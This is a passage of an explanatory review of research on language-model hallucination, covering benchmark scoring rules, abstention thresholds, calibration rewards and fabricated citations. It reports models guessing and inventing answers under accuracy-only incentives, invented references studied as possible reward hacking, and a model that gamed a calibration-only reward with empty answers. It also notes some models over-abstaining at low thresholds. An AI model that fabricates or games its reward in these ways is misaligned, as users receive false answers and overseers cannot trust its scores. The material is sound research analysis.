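Kalai and colleagues showed how much guessing can affect a score by giving the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They first asked the questions without further instructions, then asked them again with a note that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure.

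| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini led GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on accuracy. It gave about 200 more correct answers but also about 2,400 more wrong ones, or 12 for every extra correct answer. Deducting a tenth of a point for each error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead.

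When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had a small but statistically significant lead. So o4-mini's original advantage came from answering more often, not from greater factual knowledge.

The most informative comparison is between GPT-5-mini's results under two different instructions, because the model stays the same. Guessing instead of abstaining as usual raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points.

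GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. Without the instruction, 43% of the answers it gave were correct. If the instruction did not affect those answers, only about 9% of the extra answers it gave with the instruction were correct. The model could at least partly separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability Yona and colleagues call discrimination, but binary grading gave it no credit for abstaining.

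The exact figures depend on how the test is run. In a blog post, Kalai and colleagues reported earlier OpenAI results in which o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75%, while GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%. The accuracy gap was smaller in those results, but o4-mini again scored higher on accuracy while making far more errors.

Ravikumar found similar reversals in the published SimpleQA results of eight older models. When each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had left three quarters of the questions unanswered and got only 5.1% right. All eight models scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have ranked first. Accuracy hides many errors, but a ranking like that wouldn't help anyone choose an assistant.

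### How scores might shape models

The SimpleQA results show that guessing raises accuracy, but not that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess. Running a benchmark doesn't change a model, and developers decide which scores to pursue. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers optimize for scores throughout their work, including when they choose which models to release.

Ravikumar distinguishes between the reward during training, the selection of models for release, and decisions about how a product should behave in use. Changing a leaderboard's scoring would mainly affect which models are selected. It would affect training only where developers train on the same benchmark, and it would not settle how cautious a medical or legal product should be.

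A benchmark can shape training directly when developers reuse its questions and scoring rule. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, is used both as a test and for reinforcement learning. In a common form of this training, the model produces several answers to a problem, and those with above-average rewards are made more likely. If only the correct number earns a reward, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong number. Such a reward never makes abstaining more likely, and it makes abstaining less likely whenever another answer in the group is correct.

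Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K, a set of math problems, made models more prone to errors such as calling software tools they did not have. The training problems involved no tools, so Ravikumar suggests that the models had learned a general habit of always producing an answer. The reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they prompted a model to reason without any new training.

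Choosing models by accuracy can favor guessing even if nobody trains on a benchmark or wants a model that makes things up. Suppose a developer builds Model A, which abstains when unsure, and Model B, which always guesses. If the developer releases the one with the higher accuracy, users get Model B. The same thing can happen earlier in development, whenever a team compares two datasets or training methods and keeps the one that scores better.

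This explains how a test could influence models without being used to train them, but it doesn't show that developers are unable to choose differently. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI can apply that ranking to its own decisions. It also released GPT-5-mini even though the model scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so that score alone didn't decide the release. The company published the abstention and error rates of both models.

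There is little direct evidence about how companies choose which model versions to release, because outsiders rarely see the rejected ones. Kalai and three colleagues show that developers publish accuracy scores, but they don't show that those scores decide what gets released. Three of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, so they probably know a lot about how one company makes these decisions. OpenAI also has an interest in an explanation that places part of the responsibility on the wider field.

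Commercial pressure makes their account plausible. VentureBeat describes benchmarks as a tool businesses use to decide which AI system to deploy. A developer that accepts a lower accuracy score when its competitors don't may therefore lose customers to one whose model guesses more. This is a reason to expect that models are selected by score, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is.

A developer that adds one good hallucination test to dozens of accuracy tests still has a reason to prefer a model that guesses, because abstaining can lower a model's score on every test that uses binary grading. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with a minor habit, the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a response. One test can discourage that habit because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. The developer could give the hallucination test more weight, but public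 rankings may not.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) blame evaluation design for a different weakness, unreliable behavior. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related tasks. This is good evidence that single-attempt accuracy hides unreliable behavior, but weaker evidence that the choice of metric caused it. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, not missing facts.

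Even if developers select models by accuracy, that would explain only some hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluation as one of four sources. The others are limits on what any model can compute or learn, flaws in the training data, and the tension between creative and accurate writing.

Progress under the existing scoring rules also challenges the argument. Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used post-training to make their models better at abstaining, without waiting for the main benchmarks to change. If so, new scoring rules might help, but some improvement is possible without them.

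Ravikumar replies that post-training helps when a model recognizes that it is unsure, but perhaps not when it wrongly treats an answer as known. Benchmark reform would still be necessary for those errors. In support, Ravikumar cites a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that treat different wordings of the same question consistently. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including some in arithmetic. To avoid this, it needs to recognize when to say "I don't know". But the theorem is not about leaderboards, and Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for it to apply.

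Ravikumar calls the claim about post-training a conjecture and proposes a way to refute it. The test would use questions a model cannot answer, such as the current time in a town when it has no clock or search tool. If post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, Ravikumar would consider benchmark reform useful but no longer necessary. Ravikumar admits that the test is only an approximation, because a question that is impossible to answer differs from one that a model wrongly treats as easy.

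The conjecture also concerns errors that new scoring rules would struggle to reduce. If a model can't tell that its answer is likely to be wrong, rewarding it for abstaining won't give it that information. The new rules could still give developers a reason to improve the model's confidence estimates, but that would be a change to the model. Accuracy scores are more clearly an obstacle when a model can already recognize many of its likely errors and its developer loses points by letting it abstain, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

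## Scoring rules that penalize errors and state the penalty

Binary grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. One remedy is to deduct points for errors, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do this and also to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can abstain when the risk of error is too high. Their experiment suggests that such scores would reward developers for reducing hallucinations. In other tests, however, many models answered about as often whatever penalty the prompt stated.

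### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. That is more than the 0 points for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table applies the formula to a question that a model has a 60% chance of getting right and another that it has a 95% chance of getting right.

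| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 0 or 1, the model should answer both questions. With a penalty of 3 or 9, it should answer only the second. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint for 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

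Test designers can get the same threshold by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer then earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The two versions always rank models in the same order, but the gaps between their scores differ in size. At t = 0.9, a gap of 0.01 when abstentions are rewarded becomes a gap of 0.10 when errors are penalized.

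As Ravikumar points out, a model outscores a program that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold. A model that gets 80% of its attempted answers right gains an average of 0.2 points per attempt when the penalty for an error is 3 points, but loses an average of 1 point per attempt when the penalty is 9.

### Chow's rule and human exams

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of labeling it, for example when a printed character is too smudged to read. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the most likely label has a probability below a threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) restates the language-model version in terms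 of points lost relative to a correct answer, which are 1 for an abstention and 1/(1 − t) for an error. An error therefore loses four times as many points as an abstention at a threshold of 0.75, and ten times as many at 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues list exams for people that have used similar rules: India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess had an expected score of zero, and a student who could rule out one option did better on average by guessing. The AMC 12 instead rewards abstaining, with 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 25%. These rules discourage little more than blind guessing, whereas thresholds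 of 75% or 90% also rule out many educated guesses.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, stopped deducting points for wrong answers in 2016 so that students could give their best answer to every question. A common complaint about negative marking is that the score partly measures willingness to take risks. If two students know the same amount, the more timid one leaves more blanks and may get a lower score. This complaint is weaker for language models. An exam board usually wants to measure only what a student knows, but anyone choosing an assistant also needs to know how well it judges when to answer.

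### What stating the penalty adds

A benchmark can deduct points without telling the model, and most earlier work on hallucinations did so. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which explain the scoring in the prompt, whereas a *closed rubric* gives only the question. They suggest, for example, telling the model that correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy, the prompt includes an instruction to guess, as in the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

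If the penalty is hidden, no single way of answering is best, because the best choice depends on the penalty. For the two questions in the table above, a model that answers both has an expected total of 1.10 points when the penalty is 1, but −2.50 when it is 9. A model that answers only the second has expected totals of 0.90 and 0.50. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can answer both questions when it is 1 and only the second when it is 9, getting the better expected score each time.

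Stating the penalty also makes it easier for developers to agree on a test. They might never agree on the right hidden penalty, because the harm from an error depends on the question, the product and the user. Kalai and colleagues argue that a stated confidence threshold allows objective grading even if somebody picked it at random. They call the desired behavior *behavioral calibration*, which means the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

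Wu and colleagues (2025), whom the preprint credits, had already put penalties in prompts. Kalai and colleagues want to go further and add stated thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. In their blog post, they predict that fixing the main scoreboards would lead more developers to adopt techniques that reduce hallucinations.

### The Nature experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested which scoring rules would reward a developer for using such a technique. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide that accompanies their code, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.) Wei and colleagues, who created SimpleQA, wrote in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) that an ideal model would not attempt questions when it isn't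 confident of the answer, but developers have often reported only accuracy on the benchmark.

The technique was a two-sample consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, then receives the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. This works because a model that invents a date will often invent a different one the next time, but the check can't catch an error that the model makes twice. The score without the check was the average for the same two answers, so both conditions used the same pair of answers.

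For the closed rubric, the researchers collected one set of answers and rescored it at each penalty. For the open rubric, they asked the questions again at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, each time telling the model how much credit it would get for abstaining. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows each model's average score without the check and then with it. With a penalty of 0, the score equals accuracy.

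| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

All the differences are statistically significant. Adding the check would lower ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 points. With an open rubric, every model scored higher with the check at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

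### What made the difference

With L = 1, the check raised all four models' scores even when nobody told the models about the penalty (the closed-rubric column). The difference between a model's first two columns is its error rate, so the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy by 10 points. A hidden penalty of just over half a point per error would have been enough for the check to raise Gemini's score, and the other three models needed even less. A benchmark could therefore reverse the incentive by deducting points for errors, without changing its questions.

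Even without the check, stating the penalty raised scores. At a penalty of 1, they were 3 to 20 points higher under the open rubric than under the closed one. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this gain was about as large as the gain from adding the check under the closed rubric. Stating the penalty also left the check less to fix, and for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the check added fewer points under the open rubric than under the closed one.

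The open-rubric results for a penalty of 0 come from a different procedure. The prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers could not use the consistency check to trigger abstentions. Instead, they had each model choose the better of its two answers, and this choice produced the gains of 1 or 2 points in that column. The gains show that a developer could build a system that abstains when errors are penalized and picks its best answer when they aren't, without losing accuracy, but not that the consistency check itself improves accuracy.

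The experiment compares the scores of two methods, and no developer had to choose between them. It supports the claim that scoring by accuracy discourages developers from using this check and that penalizing errors encourages them to use it. It does not test whether a company would accept the extra computation. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized, and they used the models' default settings without tuning.

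At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the scoring. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Their negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and Kalai and colleagues describe them as strongly overconfident.

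The closed-rubric figures allow a rough comparison of the check and the stated penalty. With only the check, Gemini 3 Pro got 61% of the questions right and about 9% wrong, which would score about 0.34 points per question at a penalty of 3. With only the stated penalty, its score was negative. For this model, adding the check, a simple change to the surrounding software, helped much more than stating the penalty.

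### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A negative score can mean that a model overestimated its chance of being right, or that it estimated the chance well but failed to compare it with the threshold. The score alone doesn't show which. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, points out that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its chance of success. That knowledge has to come from data. In a worst-case analysis of learning from limited examples, *Answer or Abstain* proves that abstention can reduce a system's shortfall from a perfect score by at most half at a threshold of 0.75, and by at most 80% at 0.9.

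Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely reacted to penalties. They tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on HLE, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. The models answered almost every question, even with stated penalties as high as 100, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 99%. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

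The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's reported confidence. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten listed models. The reported confidence therefore contained useful information that had not affected the models' decisions. But every score remained below zero, largely because that confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on HLE, with a calibration error of about 50 points.

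It isn't clear why these models reacted so much less than the four in the Nature experiment. One possible reason is that the Nature prompts offered credit for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues threatened to deduct points for errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reviews an experiment by Zong and colleagues in which the reward for abstaining affected models' decisions much more than the error penalty did. However, Kalai and colleagues tried both wordings in a small check and got similar results. Wang and colleagues also used different questions and mostly different models from the Nature experiment.

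Moon ran the most direct independent test of the Nature proposal, using its exact wording on 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of 500 trivia questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. The rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and by only 0.8 points with it.

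Moon's other measurements show that many of the models had not learned to respect the threshold, despite the jump from 20% to 91%. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. A model that follows the rule can't do this unless its estimate of its chance of being right changes. In the worst case, decisions were inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions.

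Moon also gave models the probability that an answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. Each prompt contained this probability and an answer the model had given earlier, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.04. This suggests that better confidence estimates alone would not be enough. It doesn't prove that models can't apply a threshold, because some partly relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability.

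These were small models, and size may help, since the frontier models in the Nature experiment did adjust their abstention in the right direction. Moon also tested two models with 32 billion parameters. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above zero at a threshold of 0.75, but it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9, so it chose well which questions to answer without adapting to the penalty. Larger models can also be too cautious at low thresholds. Moon cites a result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set a 10% threshold.

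Models decide better whether to answer when they do it in smaller steps. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues got better choices by having models answer, then estimate their confidence, then work out the expected score. Software can also handle the last step. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information each question required and rate their confidence in each item. A model could answer only if its average rating was at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers made up 8.9% of the total, compared with 13.1% under ordinary step-by-step prompting.

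The share of questions answered correctly also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.7%, so Şenol's method lost roughly two correct answers for each error it prevented. The method would raise a model's score only if the penalty for an error were above about 2. A developer who saw only accuracy would reject it, as in the Nature experiment, but so would one who used a penalty of 1.

An external threshold also needs good confidence estimates. Moon adjusted models' assessments of their own answers to match how often those answers were right, then applied the threshold in software. This system became more cautious as the threshold rose, answering 46% of the questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and used it on a harder set, the system scored worse at 0.75 than a program that always abstained. A company that set its threshold using test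 questions could have the same problem when customers asked about something else.

### Unequal harms and hedged answers

A single penalty treats all errors as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an invented acronym matters less than misstating how many people an elevator can hold, and that overstating that number is worse than understating it. Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong birthday may be harmless in conversation but dangerous in a hospital that uses it to confirm a patient's treatment.

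Kalai and colleagues reply that the stated penalty doesn't have to match the real harm. Testing at several penalties measures whether a model can adapt to them, which is useful whatever the right penalty is. Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards publish results for a range of thresholds, so that readers can see how harmful errors must be before a model is no longer worth consulting. A hospital and a quiz app could then use the same results to choose different models. The results would also show that the program that always abstains can rank first only at thresholds that no model's accuracy on attempted questions exceeds.

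But a model that adapts to a stated penalty may still be unable to recognize on its own that the elevator question is the more serious one. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics could test this if the hidden penalties suited each question, though the harms would be hard to quantify.

Hedged answers are difficult to score for a different reason: "It was probably 1912, but I'm not sure" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call their own three categories a "false trichotomy", but defend them because binary grading has no category for "I don't know". They would like future tests to handle hedging, but they doubt that models should always state a probability, since few people want an assistant to tell them it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday.

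A scoring rule that gives credit for "I don't know" but penalizes a hedged error as much as a confident one would encourage models to withhold guesses that users might find helpful. This matters more if Yona and colleagues are right that models should keep answering and express their uncertainty in words.

Graders already have to decide what counts as an abstention. When Moon used the original wording, 12.7% of replies openly declined in their first sentence. The language model that graded the replies counted another 7.7% as abstentions, although they did not openly decline in their first sentence. In three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions were indirect like this, and a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none. Depending on the grader, the same replies could make a model look fairly cautious or not cautious at all. Moon's human-checked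 sample supported the language-model grader much more often than the simple program.

### Caution when no rubric is visible

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect, but reply that people guess more in exams than in everyday life. A language model can't easily make that distinction when a benchmark question looks just like a user's question. If the benchmark's instructions state that wrong guesses carry no penalty, the model can guess there and still abstain when a user asks.

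According to this argument, an open rubric can help ordinary users even though they never see it, because a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to release a cautious model. The Nature results support this. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered under the closed rubric, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was prompted to guess. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini when both were given the same instruction.

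But a test can stop penalizing caution without rewarding it. A model could follow every stated threshold and still make things up whenever the prompt doesn't mention one. It would do very well on open-rubric tests, but users would be no better off. The Nature experiment doesn't test for this because it didn't train any models. Moon's results give some reason for concern, since small changes in wording had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They abstained 55% of the time when the prompt simply permitted it and gave no threshold.

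According to the preprint, companies could put the threshold in the system message, which holds their standing instructions to the model and normally isn't shown to users. A medical assistant could then use a 90% threshold without asking patients to choose one. This would help only if the model followed the instruction, and the models that Moon and Wang and colleagues tested mostly did not.

Another option is to test how cautious a product already is. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but deliberately withholds this penalty from the providers and their systems. The score therefore reflects how each product handles ordinary questions, not how well it follows scoring instructions.

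Models have default confidence thresholds for answering, which such a test can expose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 39%. That default would be too high for a quiz that doesn't penalize errors and too low for a test with a threshold of 80%. A hidden penalty can reward developers for changing the default, but people would again disagree about how large the penalty should be. Asking the same questions with and without a stated penalty would show whether a model is cautious only when the penalty is stated.

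## What happens when the training reward changes

Many models barely change their behavior when a prompt states the penalty for an error. A developer can instead apply the penalty during post-training, by changing how many points the model earns for each kind of answer. If Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives, a model that earns points only for correct answers should learn to guess, and one that scores better for abstaining than for being wrong should learn to abstain. Experiments on small open models mostly support this prediction, but they also show that a poorly chosen reward can produce a model that answers almost no questions.

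### Overconfidence after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains some early evidence. It charts calibration on a multiple-choice exam for the pretrained model and for the model after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes rewarded answers more likely. The calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The charts cover one old model, and comparing before and after can't show which part of post-training caused the increase.

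The charts also measured confidence only by the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer options. Tian and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), found that models trained on human feedback are better calibrated when they state their confidence than when researchers read it from such probabilities. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* also cites several studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, and one by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining.

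Human raters may be one source of the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to get high scores from the reward model. Raters who don't check the facts may prefer the answer that sounds surer or looks better sourced, and the reward model will learn that preference. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

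Mohsin and colleagues attribute overconfidence after RLHF to binary grading on benchmarks. But the reward in RLHF comes from people's preferences, not benchmark scores. Penalizing errors on a leaderboard would not change what raters like, although it might give developers a reason to instruct raters differently.

### The fake-citation study

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training leads models to invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Invented references could be an example, because they make an answer look well supported to anyone who doesn't look them up. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

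The study used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct reference. A model is unlikely to remember an obscure work and can't remember one that doesn't exist, so it should behave similarly in both cases if missing knowledge is the only cause of fake references. Naboulsi expected a habit learned in training to grow fastest on questions about obscure works, where a real answer exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest.

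The main analysis covered 12 open models, three families at four training stages each, from the base model to the finished assistant. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. The table lists the four predictions.

| Prediction | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training increases fabrication most for obscure works | Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works | No |
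| Asking for references increases fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | It rose from 34% to 74% of answers in post-trained models and fell from 9% to 1% in base models | Yes |
| A detector trained on true and false statements can identify fake references from a model's internal activity | It did no better than chance, but a detector trained on references did well | Partly, in one small model |
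| A judge that sees only surface features of the references prefers post-trained answers | It preferred them in 86% of pairs | Yes |

On questions about obscure works, post-training raised the estimated share of answers with a fake reference from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished assistants. The base-model figure is low partly because those models rarely provided the references the task called for. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a reference, compared with 76% from the finished version.

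The increase is hard to explain by rewards, because most of it had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and earns no reward. Training on preferences added a smaller amount, and the final stage added nothing measurable. Imitation could still teach a model to answer when it should abstain if the examples seldom include abstentions, but that would be a problem with the examples rather than the scoring.

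The effect of asking for references was much clearer. Post-trained models made up references 28 percentage points less often when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning references, so length alone doesn't explain the result. It might instead come from post-trained models being better at following instructions, since a model that follows an instruction to cite sources without being able to check them will make some up. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't separate this explanation from reward hacking.

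Naboulsi later added three models. Fabrication still didn't grow fastest for obscure works, and the new estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Asking for references again greatly increased fabrication in post-trained models, but it had a similar effect on the only new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%.

The judge in the last row of the table scored answers by how many references they contained. When two answers had the same number of references, it picked the post-trained one only 52% of the time. Because the judge was a simple program built for the study, not a reward model that a developer had used, the result shows that a careless reward could favor models that fabricate more, but not that a developer's reward model has done so.

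The absolute rates are also uncertain, because a language model decided which references were fake. Judged by Naboulsi's own labels, 78% of the references the model called fake were fake, and it found 78% of the fake ones. The larger limitation is that Naboulsi compared existing models and did not change a reward, though other researchers have.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues trained models to give an answer together with a stated confidence, and rewarded both. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

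R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. The table shows what the formula pays.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, the expected reward is −0.4 if the model states 100% confidence and 0.09 if it states 30%. A reward for accuracy alone would average 0.3 in both cases, so it would not encourage the model to report its uncertainty accurately.

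When q = p, the expected reward simplifies to p². This always increases with p, so a well-calibrated model still gets a higher reward for finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. But when Damani and colleagues removed the accuracy term and rewarded only calibration, the model began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

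In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. They deleted one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

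| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Accuracy and calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The accuracy reward made calibration worse on the unfamiliar datasets, as the incentive account predicts. On HotpotQA the calibration error fell, but only because accuracy rose toward the model's confidence, which was nearly always above 90%. That confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

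Adding the calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated calibration error. Calibration also improved on other subjects, but the average error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7% with the calibration term and 72.9% without it, while calibration error was 10 points with the term and 26 without it. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B also became better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy, but Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell only from 36 points to 23.

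The training reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for accuracy to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the calibration term had an error of 9 points even when told to skip this analysis.

Changing the reward this way doesn't make the model wrong less often. It still answers every question, and on HotpotQA it got slightly more of them wrong than the model trained for accuracy. But its stated confidence lets users see which answers are doubtful, or lets software withhold them. A wrong answer given with 20% confidence also isn't a hallucination in the sense used here.

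### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a three-way reward that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so the models could abstain without penalty. For comparison, they trained the same models with an accuracy reward, which gave −1 for both errors and abstentions.

Both versions used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The accuracy reward gives an invented answer and "I don't know" the same −1, but the three-way reward scores "I don't know" higher. The three-way reward can therefore encourage abstention when the group contains only these two kinds of answer, but may discourage it when a correct answer raises the average.

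Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, providing retrieved documents in some tests but not others. The table gives averages over all four sets.

| Model and setting | Before training: accuracy / error rate | Accuracy reward: accuracy / error rate | Three-way reward: accuracy / error rate |
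|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
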